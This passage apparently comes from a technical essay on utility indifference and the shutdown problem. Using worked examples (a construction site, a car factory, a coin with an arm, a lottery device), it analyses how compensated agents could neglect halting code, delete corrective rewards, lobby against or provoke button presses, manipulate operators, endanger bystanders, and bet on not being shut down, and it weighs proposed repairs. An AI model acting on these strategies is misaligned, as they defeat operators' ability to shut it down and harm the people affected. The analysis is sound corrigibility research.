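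Operators can do little to prevent removal by maintaining the halting code, since an agent that gained from removing it once will gain from removing it again. They would have to make the agent lose more than it gains by removing the code, for example by building it into parts that the machines need for ordinary work. A capable agent may still find a way to separate the code from those parts.

In the third case, the agent deletes the payment itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the agent loses nothing by deleting their corrective reward, which may seem to conflict with a more general result. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent will not modify itself if it takes the effects of self-modification into account and judges the future by its current utility function. A paperclip maximiser, for instance, will not turn itself into a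 stamp collector, because a stamp collector makes fewer paperclips. An agent that optimises only instantaneous utility at each step does have an incentive to modify itself, and one unaware that it can modify itself may do so by accident.

This protection depends on the change being a loss by the agent's current standard, and for the compensated agent it may not be. In the three-step model, the value of deleting f, like that of any first action, is the normal utility that follows if nobody presses the button. Deleting f doesn't affect that utility, nor does it affect the agent's second action after a press, because f is a constant by then. The agent is therefore exactly indifferent to the deletion.

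Deleting the corrective reward does leave the agent worse off if it still has decisions to make before the press. At the concert venue, a robot that deleted the reward before working at the door would go back to giving everyone a wristband. Its expected penalty would rise from 1/300 to 1/200 per visitor, a loss of 1/600 by its current standard. It would lose nothing if it handed out the wristbands first and then deleted the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke's statement is therefore strictly true only if the deletion doesn't change the agent's behaviour before the switch.

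Without the payment, the agent would again have a motive to disable its button, so the current agent will delete the payment only if that saves more than disabling the button would waste. In the running example, disabling the button lowers utility by 1, so the current agent values deletion at 9 and keeps the payment. If disabling the button lowered utility by only 0.001, any saving above 0.001 would make deletion worthwhile. Deletion would probably save something, because calculating the payment requires two estimates of expected value after every partial history.

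Unlike neglect or removal, deletion leaves the button and the wiring intact. The altered agent may maintain them, since it now cares about its shutdown utility, but it no longer has any reason to let its operators decide when to use the button.

### Two desiderata in conflict

Soares and colleagues attribute the failure to a tension between their desideratum 4, which requires obedient subagents, and desideratum 5, which requires the agent to otherwise maximise its normal utility. Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility by the same five desiderata, so the tension matters beyond the design in which it was first found.

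If desideratum 5 means that before a press the agent must act exactly like a maximiser of normal utility that expects no press, it is incompatible with requiring the agent to maintain its shutdown mechanism. Such a maximiser chooses the careless build to gain 0.01 utility, so the agent must too. Changing the formula for the compensatory reward cannot prevent this, because every utility function that meets the requirement leads to the same first action. In *Indifference utility functions*, Armstrong describes the compensatory rewards as being there simply to make the AI behave like a pure u-maximiser until somebody presses the button, and by that standard an agent that neglects its shutdown mechanism is working as intended.

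Soares and colleagues consider this problem harder to fix than the agent's habit of managing the news. They suggest that reasoning differently about the no-press branch might fix that habit, but the agent's belief that it will be compensated for damage seems to them central to the balancing technique.

The word "otherwise" in desideratum 5 could instead be read as giving priority to desideratum 4, so that the agent may give up some normal utility to maintain its shutdown mechanism. Repairs that restore an incentive to maintain the mechanism, such as Holtman's safety layer, follow this reading. The designer then has to decide how much utility the agent should give up. Soares and colleagues leave this open, but they rule out telling the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter how much utility it loses, because it would use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still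 shut down.

Suppose the software on the careful site has a 1 per cent chance of failing to stop the machines, and each check halves this chance but lowers normal utility by 0.01. Ten checks lower normal utility by 0.1 and reduce the chance of failure to less than one in 100,000. An agent that must preserve its shutdown behaviour, however much normal utility it loses, keeps checking. After about a thousand checks, it has lost all the normal utility that the building was worth.

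An uncompensated agent facing a press probability of 0.4 would stop after nine checks, because a tenth would lose more utility than it gained. That calculation depends on the probability of a press and on how a unit of shutdown utility compares with a unit of normal utility. The compensation term was designed to make both irrelevant to the agent's first action. If the programmers make them relevant again by weighting shutdown utility by the actual probability of a press, the agent will maintain its shutdown mechanism, but it will also have a reason to change that probability.

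## Can the agent be given a reason to maintain the mechanism?

The compensated agent neglects its shutdown mechanism because the compensatory reward offsets any loss the neglect causes after the shutdown button is pressed. A fix has to leave the agent with some of that loss without giving it a reason to cause or prevent a press. It also has to limit how much maintenance the agent does, because an agent that must preserve the mechanism above all else will never finish checking it.

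### Leaving a fraction of the reward uncancelled

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested subtracting only (1 − ε) times the value of the later reward, to make the payment more stable against deletion. The same change gives the agent a small stake in shutting down well. In the three-step model, the payment becomes v_N(a₁) − (1 − ε) × v_S(a₁), and the total expected utility of a first action is

E[U; a₁] = v_N(a₁) + ε × p × v_S(a₁)

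where p is the probability of a press after that action. (In Theorem 6, ε stood for a cost. Here it is the fraction of shutdown utility that the payment leaves uncancelled.)

A tiny fraction is enough to make the agent write the halting code. When p is 0.4, the careless build is worth 10 − 400ε and the careful one is worth 9.99 + 0.8ε, so the agent builds carefully once ε exceeds about 0.000025.

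Getting the agent to do more maintenance requires a larger ε. Suppose again that the careful software has a 1 per cent chance of failing to stop the machines, and that each check halves this chance and lowers normal utility by 0.01. The last column of the table shows the maximum normal utility the agent would give up, after building the site, to rule out a press or to make one certain.

| ε | Build | Checks | Chance that the machines ignore a press | What the agent would give up |
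|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | careless | 0 | 100% | 0.004 to prevent a press |
| 0.001 | careful | 0 | 1% | 0.003 to prevent a press |
| 0.01 | careful | 2 | 0.25% | 0.002 to prevent a press |
| 0.1 | careful | 5 | 0.03% | 0.1 to ensure a press |
| 1 | careful | 8 | 0.004% | 1.2 to ensure a press |

In the first three rows, the machines are unreliable enough that the agent expects negative shutdown utility, so it prefers to avoid a press. In the last two rows, it expects positive shutdown utility, so it prefers a press. The amounts are small when ε is small, but under full compensation they are all zero.

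The agent can also prevent a press instead of maintaining the mechanism. At ε = 0.01, it gives up 0.03 in normal utility for the careful build and two checks. If it can rule out a press by giving up less than that, it will do so and leave the machines without halting code.

The programmers also have to choose the overall level of shutdown utility again. If they add 100 to every value of U_S, one unit of that remains at ε = 0.01, and the agent would give up about 0.6 units to make a press certain.

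None of this arises in Armstrong and O'Rourke's own setting, where the switch comes at a fixed time whatever the agent does. Even there, ε has an upper limit. In their concert example, the modified robot behaves as Theorem 17 describes only if ε is below 1/297, or about 0.0034. Giving a wristband to a visitor who looks too young adds 1/300 to the robot's expected penalty and 0.99 to its expected reward at the bar, so above this limit the robot goes back to giving everyone a wristband.

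With this design, nobody has to define adequate maintenance. The agent stops when the next check would lose more utility than it is expected to gain, so it does not do too much maintenance by its own standard. But that standard depends on p and on the programmers' choice of ε and the scale of U_S. An agent that thinks the chance of a press is one in a million will choose the careless build at any ε up to 1, so the agent will do the least to maintain a button that operators expect to use only in a rare emergency.

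### A floor under shutdown performance

Holtman keeps the compensation whole and adds a separate incentive for maintenance. His agent runs the car factory described earlier, in which a petrol car earns 2 before the press and −2 afterwards, and an electric car always earns 1. At the press it receives a single payment:

f_c = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

Here x is the state of the world when the press happens. V_N(x) is the total discounted reward that an agent pursuing the normal reward would earn from x onwards, and V_S(x) is the corresponding total for an agent pursuing the shutdown reward.

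The 2015 term starts one action before the press and averages over the futures in which no press follows. In Holtman's simulation, the agent could predict the press with certainty, so there were no such futures and the average was undefined. Holtman used zero instead, and the agent lobbied to delay the press. He then removed the condition that no press follows but still started one action back, and agents with strong lobbying power lobbied for an earlier press. This calculation counts the last action again. If the agent spent that action lobbying, it also built nine petrol cars, which are worth 18 by the normal reward and −18 by the shutdown reward, so the payment includes an unearned bonus of 36. The agent wants this bonus early because it discounts later rewards. With f_c, which starts from the press itself, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and did not lobby at any of the five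 lobbying strengths he tested.

After the press, the real factory makes electric cars, but V_N(x) rewards the agent as if the factory still made petrol cars. Holtman describes this hypothetical petrol-car factory as a virtual universe, and before the press the agent plans as though its future lies there. In one simulation, the agent can interrupt production to build a line that makes 20 petrol cars per step instead of ten. It builds the line even at step six, immediately before the press, and never uses it.

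It also turns down investments that would help it after the press. At step three it can build a line that makes 20 electric cars per step instead of ten. It correctly predicts that it will build only electric cars from step seven, so the line would double its output for the rest of the run. But 20 electric cars earn no more than the ten petrol cars it can already build, so the line would not increase the virtual factory's earnings. When the line makes 25 electric cars per step, the agent invests, because the virtual factory would then switch to electric cars too.

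Holtman's remedy is a second term, g_c, which he adds to the normal reward:

g_c = −10,000 if V_S(x) < τ, and 0 otherwise

At every step, the agent loses 10,000 if an agent pursuing the shutdown reward from the current state could not earn at least τ, which he sets at 5. This penalty is part of the normal reward, which the compensation preserves. A penalty in the shutdown utility would instead cancel out of the first decision, as in the construction site example. V_N(x) includes the penalty, so it also applies throughout the virtual continuation. The agent therefore faces the same penalties no matter when the press comes, and g_c gives it no reason to lobby.

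To test the term, Holtman adds a physical process that at step ten will destroy the agent's ability to build electric cars. The agent can stop the process at step three if it builds one car fewer. In the traces below, `p` and `e` stand for building petrol and electric cars, `>` for lobbying for a later press, `S` for stopping the process, `#` for the press, `*` for the destruction of the electric line, and `o` for doing nothing.

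| Agent | Trace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | `>>S>>>>>>p#eeeee` | saves the electric line, but lobbies for delay |
| f_c only | `pppppp#eee*ooooo…` | does not lobby, but loses the line and then does nothing |
| f_c and g_c | `ppSppp#eeeeeeeee…` | saves the line and does not lobby |

In a second simulation, the agent can build another petrol line at step three, run by a subagent that either obeys a stop signal or cannot process one. Both versions cost the same. With f_c alone, the agent is indifferent between them. With g_c, it builds the one that stops, because an unstoppable line would lose 20 per step after a press while the main line earned only 10, putting V_S below the floor.

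The stoppable line still builds ten more petrol cars after the press, because the compensated agents send the signal only then and it takes one step to arrive. The uncompensated agent sends the signal one step earlier, so it arrives in time for the press.

Holtman also tests partial compensation here, by giving the agent 0.9 times f_c and omitting g_c. This agent builds the stoppable line but lobbies twice for a later press. His change differs from the ε modification because it reduces the bonus as well as the penalty. The agent therefore loses a tenth of the difference between V_N and V_S from a press, which gives it an incentive to delay the press. If he had reduced only the penalty, as Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest, the agent would have gained a tenth of V_S from a press and had an incentive to hasten it.

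The agent's own code needs less protection from g_c than its machinery does. Soares and colleagues placed the utility function outside the world, where nothing could damage it, and Holtman attributes part of their negative result to this. In his model, the reward function is part of the world and the agent can rewrite it. Suppose it changes the shutdown reward so that petrol cars earn 1.5. After the button press, it would keep building them and lose 20 per step by the original reward, while f_c would still subtract the 10 per step that an agent with the original reward would have earned. The change would make it 30 per step worse off, so the agent leaves the code alone. If the electric line breaks instead, an agent with the original reward could not build electric cars either, so V_S falls, the payment rises by the same amount, and the agent loses nothing.

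### Setting the floor, and paying for it

With g_c, the designer must state how much shutdown performance is enough, and the agent has no reason to exceed it. Holtman aims to make shutdown behaviour "minimally successful", and a τ of 5 is low. A line that can build only one electric car per step meets it with seven steps left to run, so the agent could let the line lose nine-tenths of its capacity if that allowed it to build any more petrol cars.

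On the construction site, suppose the agent loses 10,000 if its expected shutdown utility falls below τ. If τ is 0, it builds carefully and runs three checks, and if τ is 1.9, it runs seven. Neither number of checks depends on the probability of a press. If τ is 2, the agent could avoid the penalty only if the machines were certain to stop, which no number of checks can guarantee. Since every action then incurs the penalty, it no longer affects the agent's choice, and the agent goes back to the careless build and does no maintenance.

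The floor has the same gaps as the shutdown reward. Holtman's example is a subagent that builds only petrol engines. The shutdown reward counts finished petrol cars, so an engine line that nobody can stop does not lower V_S, and g_c does not deter the agent from building one. He expects capable agents to keep control of their subagents anyway, because they cannot be sure which subgoals they will pursue later, and he assumes in his proofs that this is enough. He also suggests that society could make stoppable components the cheapest. Penalising unstoppable subagents directly would require definitions of "subagent" and "stopped" with few loopholes.

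In a predictable world, the agent spends only what it needs to reach the floor, but unlikely hazards could lead it to overspend. A one-in-10,000 chance of falling below the floor for a single step has an expected loss of 1, which is a tenth of everything the agent could earn on the construction site.

Holtman discusses this danger for another penalty of the same size, which protects the reward function. A visitor called the Bribal Cat offers the agent petrol cars to give up its compensation term. With f_c alone, the agent refuses four cars and accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it refuses 5,004 and accepts 5,006. Holtman warns that too high a penalty in a richer world would lead an agent to build elaborate defences against events such as meteorite strikes. Such a penalty would also make the agent easy to extort. Someone who threatened to alter its reward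 function unless it handed over two petrol cars, worth 4, would get them if the agent thought the threat had more than about a 1 in 2,500 chance of succeeding.

An agent will accept any finite penalty if the reward for doing so is large enough. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Benavoli and colleagues have proved that no ordinary utility scale can express an absolute ban on ignoring an order to shut down. The penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task, so the designer has to rank the stop command above every other objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses such a ranking for the mechanism itself. Its agent must leave the predicted probability of a successful shutdown unchanged, and it maximises its task utility only within that limit. Nobody has to choose a minimum probability, because the standard is whatever the probability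 was before the agent acted. This standard does not require the agent to keep improving the mechanism through endless checks. But if the agent can avoid lowering the probability only by giving up most of its task, the ranking requires that sacrifice, whereas g_c would at some point let the agent stop making it. Thorstad leaves the repair and preservation of safety measures outside the shutdown problem.

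### What Holtman's proofs assume

Holtman proves that his agent acts like an agent with the normal reward, including g_c, until the press, and like an agent with the shutdown reward afterwards. The proof needs three assumptions:

1. The agent's best action always leaves its reward function intact, which excludes visitors like the Cat.
2. A reward function assigns the same value to an event whichever agent is using it.
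3. The rest of the world does not react to which reward function the agent's computer contains.

Holtman's proof does not establish that the agent maintains its actuators or leaves the button alone. For maintenance, he relies on the simulations and on the world not being actively hostile. In the simulations, the agent disabled the button when it could build 1 per cent more cars during that step, so designers have to ensure that the agent loses more than it gains by interfering. He also reports that an agent can provably meet all his requirements and still have other reasons to lobby.

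The third assumption matters because f_c still subtracts a value that the agent can influence. Suppose the agent builds a device that reads its reward function and slows the electric line if that function is the pure shutdown reward. The device never activates, because the real agent keeps the full reward function even after a press. But f_c subtracts what an agent with the pure shutdown reward would earn, and that hypothetical agent would trigger the device and earn less. The subtracted value is therefore smaller, which makes the compensatory reward larger. In the simulations, the agent built the device and lobbied for an earlier press to get the compensatory reward sooner. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage.

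Holtman first considers shielding the computer so that no device can read it. But an agent with a flawed model of physics might still believe that its device would work, which would be enough to motivate it. His preferred solution calculates the subtracted term for an agent that carries the full reward function but acts on the shutdown part, so the device has nothing to detect. The proof for this version needs only an assumption like the first. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims that its own method works even when the agent is aware of the method, and that it allows learning without a model of the world, whereas Holtman's agent has to calculate two long-run values from such a model.

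### When indifference is enough for control

Carey and Everitt define the behaviour operators need from an agent, regardless of what produces it. They call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. The agent must be obedient, meaning that it and its subagents would shut down if the human asked, even in situations where the human would not in fact ask. It must ensure that the human is vigilant. It must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down would leave the human's expected utility at or above the neutral level. Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that a vigilant human would never find it worth shutting down.

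The weak form of shutdown instructability requires obedience only to requests that actually arise. By their Proposition 16, utility indifference secures this weak form under the four assumptions listed earlier. The first two assumptions ensure that, after the agent's first decision, the human is still vigilant and the agent can still shut down. The designers then set the shutdown utility to −k for failing to shut down, with k large enough to make obedience the better second decision. In the proof, k must exceed 2ζ divided by the probability that a request arises and the agent ignores it, where ζ is the largest expected normal utility, in absolute value, of any policy given no request. If ζ is 10, a request comes with probability 0.4, and the agent would always ignore it, k must exceed 50. If the agent would ignore only one such request in a thousand, k must exceed 50,000.

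The second assumption takes for granted that the agent maintains the mechanism, but no value of k ensures this. On the construction site, the careless build is the best first decision by normal utility. No second decision can then stop the machines, so the assumption is false and the proposition does not apply. The assumption would be false even if the halting code did not reduce normal utility, because it covers every first decision tied for best, and the careless build would be one of them. The operators would have to arrange the work so that neglecting the mechanism always reduces the agent's normal utility. They would also have to define what counts as having shut down. Overspending is not a problem here, since the agent spends nothing on the mechanism for its own sake.

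In an appendix, Carey and Everitt give an example in which the agent is able to shut down but the first assumption fails. A human is equally likely to want the agent on or off and, if left alone, makes the right request. The agent can manipulate the human, and half the time this stops a human who wants it off from asking. Its normal reward is 1 for running, plus a bonus γ for manipulating. Given no request, manipulating the human earns γ more than leaving them alone, so a utility-indifferent agent manipulates however small γ is, and then obeys every request it receives.

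In a quarter of cases, the agent keeps running when the human wants it off, and the human loses 4 units of utility each time. Carey and Everitt put the human's expected utility at −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent always shut down. (That figure requires running to be worth 1.5 to a human who wants the agent on. Their printed formula gives −1, apparently by mistake.) A variant of the method that also prepares the agent for a request leads to the same policy.

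Neither the ε modification nor g_c would change this agent's choice. Manipulation does not affect how well the agent can shut down, so its expected shutdown utility after a request is the same whether or not it manipulates. To choose differently, the agent would need a reason to care whether the request comes when it should, but both repairs reward only what happens after a request.

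## How can the agent profit by betting on not being shut down?

Before anyone presses the button, the compensated agent ranks its plans by v_N, the normal utility it expects given that nobody presses it. It can raise a plan's score in two ways without making any outcome better. It can arrange for the button to be pressed when its luck is bad, so that the no-press cases it counts are mostly ones with good luck. It can also accept bets that pay a little if nobody presses the button and lose a lot if somebody does, because it doesn't count the losses. Unlike the first method, betting requires no influence over the button, only somebody to bet with.

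### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues illustrate the tie with a fair coin. Normal utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if tails. The agent can watch the toss, or first build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. Nobody else touches the button.

If the agent watches, its score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the score is

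v_N(arm) = P(heads | no press) × 10 + P(tails | no press) × 0 = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The coin still lands tails half the time. When it does, the arm presses the button, and the agent receives its shutdown utility plus the compensation term. These add up to 10, because the term raises the agent's utility to what it would have expected without a press, and without a press the coin would have shown heads. The agent therefore gets a utility of 10 whichever way the coin lands, although on tails the operators are left with a losing flip and an agent that has shut itself down.

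More generally, v_N is an average over outcomes in which each outcome's weight is its probability times the chance that no press accompanies it:

v_N = Σ P(outcome) × P(no press | outcome) × U_N(outcome) / Σ P(outcome) × P(no press | outcome)

Making a press more likely after an outcome reduces that outcome's weight. The agent therefore gains from a press after an outcome worse than its average and loses from a press after a better one. If a press is equally likely after every outcome, its probability cancels out of the fraction.

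| First action | Chance of a press | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the toss | 0 | 5 |
| Build an arm that presses at random, half the time | 0.5 | 5 |
| Build an arm that presses on tails | 0.5 | 10 |
| Build an arm that presses on heads | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent would give up nothing for the random arm but almost 5 units of normal utility for the arm that presses on tails, although both make a press equally likely. The design can therefore violate desideratum 3, which forbids any incentive to cause a press, without contradicting Theorem 4. By that theorem, the agent gives up nothing merely to change the probability of a press, but it will give up utility to change which outcomes a press accompanies. Carey and Everitt describe utility-indifferent agents as imagining that their first decision does not influence the human's request, so that they have no incentive to control it. This is correct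 for how often the request comes, but their algorithm conditions on there being no request, so it also rewards the arm that presses on tails.

The trick depends on when the agent sees the coin. In the three-step model, the agent learns about the coin and the press in the same observation. If it instead saw tails first and then recalculated its compensatory reward, as a long-running agent would, it would expect 0 from carrying on. The reward for a press would then also be 0, so the agent would gain nothing from the arm. To profit from the arm, a long-running agent must avoid looking at the coin until the arm has acted.

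### Fallenstein's lottery

Fallenstein replaced the coin with a lottery ticket in 2014. Suppose the agent expects a normal utility of 10 from its work, and a ticket costs 5 and pays 100 with probability 0.001. Buying the ticket alone lowers the expected total to 10 − 5 + 0.001 × 100 = 5.1. But if the agent also builds a device that presses the button after every losing draw, the button stays unpressed only when the ticket wins, and the plan scores 10 − 5 + 100 = 105.

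The odds don't affect the score, so a ticket with one chance in a million also scores 105, and the agent would spend up to 100 units on either ticket. With the one-in-a-thousand ticket, it wastes 5 units and shuts down in 999 cases out of 1,000. This kind of plan is known as an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's novels, because the agent acts as though it could make arbitrarily unlikely events happen.

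The device has to be reliable, since every loss that it misses stays in the no-press branch.

| How often the device fails after a loss | Chance of a win given no press | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 105 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 50% | 55 |
| 1 time in 100 | 9.1% | 14.1 |
| 1 time in 50 | 4.8% | 9.8 |

The agent buys the ticket only if the device fails less than about 1.9 per cent of the time. For a ticket with one chance in a million, the limit is about 19 failures in a million, so a ticket with longer odds requires a more reliable device.

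Holtman tested this kind of gamble in his simulated car factory. At step three, the agent can build an arm without diverting any production and gamble that step's output. If it wins, it builds 20 cars instead of ten. If it loses, it builds none and the arm presses the button. He tried chances of winning from 0.3 to 0.7. An agent without compensation gambled only at 0.7, because a loss would also end petrol production early. The agent with the 2015 term gambled every time, even at 0.3, where the gamble produces an average of six cars instead of ten.

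The theory predicts this, but the simulation probably gives the agent a second motive. The agent gets no bonus when the public presses the button on its own, because Holtman sets the undefined value to zero. It does get a proper bonus when the press follows a lost gamble, which would make losing attractive in itself.

Holtman's agent, with f_c and g_c, gambled when the probability of winning was 0.6 or 0.7 and was indifferent at 0.5, as the odds alone would suggest. Its compensatory reward is based on the state of the world when the button is pressed. By then the gamble is already lost, so the reward doesn't make up for the lost cars. The agent still built an arm that could press its own button, which Holtman counts as a failure of desideratum 3. He expects the agent to skip the arm if building one takes significant resources and it can take the same gamble without one. An agent with the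 2015 term would still build the arm under those conditions, as long as it gained more than it used up, because it values the arm itself.

### Provoked presses and disabled safeguards

An agent that cannot reach its button can get the operators to press it. Soares and colleagues warn that it may commit itself in advance to destructive acts whenever something disappoints it. In the coin example, it might program a crane to swing over a busy footpath on tails. Suppose this alarms the operators into pressing the button nine times in ten, and in the tenth case the damage lowers normal utility from 0 to −5. The score is then

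(0.5 × 10 + 0.05 × (−5)) / (0.5 + 0.05) = 8.6

which beats the 5 for watching. The agent would still program the crane if the damage lowered normal utility to −44. Most of the damage happens in futures where the operators press the button, and the agent ignores those when it calculates v_N. More vigilant operators make this worse. If they always pressed the button after such a swing, the plan would score 10 however much damage the crane did.

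For the same reason, the agent has a motive to prevent button presses that would follow good news, which violates desideratum 2. If somebody has already installed an arm that presses the button when the coin lands heads, the agent's score is 0, and removing the arm raises it to 5.

The operators themselves can have the same effect as this arm. They don't fully trust normal utility, so an outcome with very high normal utility may alarm them. If an agent that maximises human satisfaction finds that drugs work best, a drugged population has very high normal utility but gives the operators a good reason to shut the agent down. Suppose such a plan has an even chance of success, success is worth 10 and failure 0, and the operators would press the button after nine successes in ten. The plan scores 0.05 × 10 / 0.55 = 0.9. If the agent first persuades the operators that nothing is wrong, the score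 rises to 5, so it would give up about 4 units of normal utility to change their minds. Soares and colleagues foresee an agent that modifies its programmers for this reason. Carey and Everitt exclude the case from their guarantee by assuming that the human remains vigilant.

Thorstad, who would drop desideratum 3, could accept the arm that presses when the coin lands tails, since it harms nobody. The crane is harder to accept because the agent endangers people to get itself shut down. It does this in response to an outcome that is bad luck according to its utility function, but that function may be wrong, and the outcome need not be a catastrophe that a shutdown would avert.

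### Side bets on the press

An agent can also bet on the press without influencing it. Suppose a customer who depends on the agent's work wants insurance against its shutdown. The customer pays the agent 1 unit if no press comes, and the agent pays the customer 100 if one does. At a press probability of 0.4, the true expectation is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 100 = −39.4

The agent counts only what happens if the button isn't pressed, so it values the bet at +1 and accepts. It would accept just as readily if the payout were a million.

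The compensation term offsets the agent's loss from the bet. If shutdown utility includes the payout, losing the bet lowers v_S from 2 to −98. Since v_N has risen from 10 to 11, the compensation term becomes 11 + 98 = 109, and the press branch is worth −98 + 109 = 11, the same as the no-press branch. If shutdown utility doesn't depend on money, there is no loss to offset. In both cases somebody has to pay the 100, and the customer now has a reason to get the button pressed.

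Most real bets would be ordinary decisions rather than explicit wagers. An agent might take a loan that it must repay immediately if it shuts down, or promise deliveries with heavy penalties for stopping. The careless build on the construction site is also a bet of this kind.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a related result for what they call unriggable events, whose probability the agent's choice of policy cannot change. Suppose an agent receives a constant reward c if an unriggable event Z happens and an ordinary reward R if it doesn't. The value of a policy is

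P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × (expected R given not Z)

The policy affects only the last factor, so the agent behaves exactly like an R-maximiser that treats Z as impossible (their Theorem 13). If Z is a coin landing heads, the agent will bet on tails at any odds, because the bet doesn't change its reward when the coin lands heads.

A button press is usually riggable, so a constant reward for it would have the same defect as a fixed payment. The compensation term removes that defect, but the agent can still build arms and place bets. Using an unriggable event rules out the arms, because an arm changes the event's probability once the coin has landed. However, an agent whose payment depends on a random event may still bet on whether the shutdown signal gets through.

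Armstrong and O'Rourke use this behaviour as a tool and call it effective disbelief. In their concert example, if the robot receives reward only for the few visitors whom human staff check, it acts as though staff check everyone and gives wristbands only to visitors it believes are old enough. A designer who wants this caution must also prevent the robot from betting with anyone on whether staff will check the next visitor.

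### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues compare the compensated agent's behaviour to evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theory recommends the act that does most to cause one. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories in the same form. For an act A, let K be the facts that the act cannot influence, C the facts that it can, and u the utility of the result:

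evidential value of A = Σ P(K | A) × Σ P(C | K, A) × u

causal value of A = Σ P(K) × Σ P(C | K, A) × u

The formulas differ only in whether the act counts as evidence about K. In *Causal decision theory* (1988, first published in 1981), Lewis objected that the evidential approach recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that the complaint is about favouring acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would.

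*Exploiting EDT* (Fallenstein, 2014) shows how expensive this can be. An evidential agent invests in shares and sees a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would lose it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent's decisions finds out whether the scandal is coming, and sends a letter asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is proof that there is no scandal, so the agent pays. The payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal, and the expected loss from the scandal was only $600,000 before the letter arrived.

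In the coin example, the result of the toss belongs to K because building an arm cannot affect it. But the compensated agent replaces P(K) with P(K | no press, A), which gives heads a probability of 1 when the arm is in place.

The comparison has limits, because the fault lies in the utility function and not in the agent's decision theory. An evidential agent with a normal utility function would not build the arm, since building it is no evidence about the coin. A causal agent with the compensated utility function would build it, because the arm causes the agent to receive 10 after tails. Replacing the agent's decision theory would therefore not help unless the designers also changed how the payment is calculated, for example by defining the no-press branch causally. A commenter on Fallenstein's post noted another difference: with advance warning, the investor would send the researcher's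 emails straight to spam, whereas the compensated agent sets up the trick itself.

Philosophers still dispute whether managing the news is always irrational. Lewis relied on Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave a visible $1,000 alone. Evidential decision theory recommends leaving the $1,000. Isaacs and Levinstein consider this weak evidence for Lewis's charge, because other theories that don't involve managing the news also recommend leaving it.

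Isaacs and Levinstein offer a different case, in which a fair coin has already settled whether captors will free or torture a prisoner. In each of two rounds, a light indicates the result with 90 per cent reliability, and red stands for torture. A prisoner who sees red can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory, and he knows that he always makes the same choice. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90 per cent chance of torture. If he does pay, the red light he sees may be rigged, so his estimate falls to between 50 and 90 per cent. Under evidential decision theory, he should pay, although paying doesn't affect whether he is tortured. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the calculation depends on a disputed view of how to update beliefs in cases of memory loss.

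The arm, too, changes only what a signal indicates. It leaves the operators worse off whether or not the agent's reasoning is sound, so they can object to it without settling the dispute about rationality.

### Fixed weights for the two branches

Programmers could instead try to make the agent ignore the probability of a press by giving the branches fixed weights. Arbital's *Utility indifference* considers an agent that scores an action a as

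0.75 × E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; a]

whatever the real probability of a press. This needs no compensation term, and shutdown utility counts again. On the construction site, the careful build scores 0.75 × 9.99 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.99 and the careless one 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−1000) = −242.5, so the agent writes the halting code.

But the score still conditions on whether the button is pressed, so the arm still raises it. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, which is very bad by normal utility. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. An unpressed button now means a miss, and the no-press branch has a weight of 0.75, so the agent acts as though it had cut the chance of a hit to 25 per cent. Arbital calls a button used this way an "outcome pump". In the same way, the agent can treat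 any lottery ticket as having a 75 per cent chance of winning. The ticket and device described earlier would score 0.75 × 105 + 0.25 × 2 = 79.25, compared with 8 for the agent's ordinary work.

Side bets also remain a problem, although a smaller one if shutdown utility counts the losses. The agent would then refuse to insure the customer, but it would still bet as though the chance of a press were 25 per cent. If the real chance is 40 per cent, it will accept a bet that gains 1 if there is no press and loses 2 if there is. It values this bet at 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, but the true expected value is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

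Fixed weights remove one motive for pressing the button. An agent that switches from normal to shutdown utility when the button is pressed might press it on seeing the asteroid coming, because a hit is less bad by shutdown utility. With fixed weights, the agent gains nothing from pressing the button, but it acts as though it could move the asteroid into the branch where the button is pressed.

Using the correct probability as the weight does not solve the problem either. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule under which the agent looks for an action that is best at some assumed probability of a press and also makes that assumption true. Arbital first examines a simple version of the rule and argues that no such action exists in the asteroid case. Suppose the agent starts by assuming a 10 per cent chance of a press. Committing to press the button only if the asteroid hits then seems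 to cut the chance of a hit to 10 per cent. But this commitment makes the real chance of a press 99 per cent. At that weight, committing to press only if the asteroid misses looks better, because a hit then happens only in the no-press branch, which has a weight of 1 per cent. That plan makes a press only 1 per cent likely, so the original commitment looks better again, and the agent keeps switching between the two.

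## Do the bets stop if the payment depends on a random event?

An agent can bet on not being shut down because the 2015 compensation term takes its bonus from the futures where the button isn't pressed, and the agent has some influence over which futures those are. Armstrong's original construction instead takes the bonus from one outcome of a random event. If the agent can't influence the event, it gains nothing from arms and lottery devices, but it will still bet on the event itself.

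### Worlds with the same history

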